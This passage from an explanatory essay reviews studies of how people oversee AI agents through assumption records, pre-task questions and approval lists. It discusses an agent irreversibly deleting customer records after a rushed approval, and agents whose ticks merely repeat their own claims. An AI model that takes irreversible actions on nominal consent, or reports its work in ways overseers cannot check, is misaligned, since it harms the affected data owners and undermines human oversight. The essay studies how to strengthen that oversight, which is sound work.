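The fourth shortcut is a problem even if the record is accurate. An entry about an unfamiliar software library doesn't give the developer the knowledge to judge it. The marketing manager likewise can't judge an entry about database backups, but she is well qualified to decide what "inactive" means. Records probably help most with choices that depend on the overseer's own wishes or expertise.

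The 17 developers were experienced, and 12 worked for the same company as the researchers. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which may be why they seldom watched the agents work. But one developer working on a larger system read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know how the code worked.

### Why the results differ

Aporia may have had better results than reading afterwards because a person who answers a question beforehand doesn't have to find a mistake in finished work. But participants in He and colleagues' planning experiment also intervened beforehand, and they often made plans worse. This may be because they were asked to repair instructions for a machine, whereas Aporia asked people what they wanted. The manager can say whether she wants to keep purchase histories without knowing how to write a database query.

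Answering may also take more thought than viewing. Sabouri and colleagues cite two earlier pieces of research on effort and reliance on AI. Buçinca and colleagues found that interfaces that forced people to think reduced their overreliance on AI, although people preferred the less demanding interfaces, with which they did worse. Work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests that people rely less on wrong answers when an explanation makes checking easier. If checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth, they accept what the AI gives them. Yes-or-no questions take little effort to answer, but it is even easier to approve without thinking, as the participant who kept clicking "yes" did.

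A third possible explanation is that Aporia's agent ran a set of tests for every decision, even if the programmer never read them. The share of wrong beliefs could have fallen because people understood the software better, or because the software followed their decisions more closely. In the browser experiment, by contrast, the ticks only repeated the agent's claims. A test would be more trustworthy than prose, but it can also be based on a misreading of the decision.

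The studies also measured different things. Kasibatla and colleagues measured whether people knew what their software did, where no single design was correct, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured whether people could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Both results could be true of the same record. It might help the manager remember her own definition of "inactive" without helping her notice that the query uses the wrong column.

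Most of the studies changed several things at once, so they can't settle which explanation is right:

| Study | Main comparison | What it doesn't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Trace with or without requirements and assumptions | The assumptions from the ticks, links and highlighted text |
| Kasibatla and colleagues | Aporia or Claude Code | The questions from the Decision Bank and the tests |
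| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Editable or fixed assumptions | Editing from the new layout and extra tools for checking |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Pausing at each step or summarising at the end | The pauses from the explanations and editing tools |
| He and colleagues | Involvement in planning, execution, both or neither | Any effect of assumption records, which no group had |

A better experiment would give all participants the same tasks and the same agent, which would interpret most requirements soundly but a few wrongly. One group would answer questions before the agent starts, another would read a record of its assumptions afterwards, a third would do both, and a fourth would do neither. If the researchers left out automatic tests, or gave them to everyone, they could measure the separate effects of the questions and the record.

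### Do records only shift the blame?

Suppose the agent gives the manager a list of eighty entries at 5.30 p.m., she clicks "approve", and it deletes the customer records at 6 p.m. When she later discovers the loss, the company can point out that the deletion was on the list, which makes her look responsible even though the list gave her no realistic chance to prevent the mistake.

Some evidence supports this objection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and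 found this ineffective and frustrating. A reviewer's signature after such a check would be weak evidence that the grades were right.

Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. They make it easier to see what a record can and can't contribute:

| Condition | What the manager needs | What a record contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to stop or reverse the deletion | Nothing, unless the software waits for her answer |
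| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the mistake | The choice, the alternatives and what the agent didn't check |
| Self-control | A state in which she can act deliberately, without exhaustion, for example | Nothing directly, and a long list may make this worse |
| Fitting intentions | The motivation to review the work properly | Little, if she regards it as a formality |

A record alone therefore can't make someone an effective overseer. A company that gives the manager only a list meets at most one of the four conditions.

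The best reply is that the same record can also protect the manager. Without it, people could still blame her, because she gave the instruction and received the report. With it, an investigator could see that the agent chose deletion at 2.10 p.m., that the software displayed the choice among eighty others at 5.30 p.m., and that she had half an hour to respond. This would suggest that the people who designed the process were at fault. To protect her, the record must distinguish entries she only saw from entries she confirmed, and silence should never count as permission for an action that nobody can undo.

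This reply is an argument about how to design records, since none of these experiments examined how people assign blame. It also doesn't address the manager who confirms an entry without understanding it. A company could use the researchers' method to find out how often that happens, by occasionally putting a wrong choice into a practice task and counting how many overseers catch it. If only about half do, as in the browser experiment, the company shouldn't treat their approval as sufficient protection for the customers' data.
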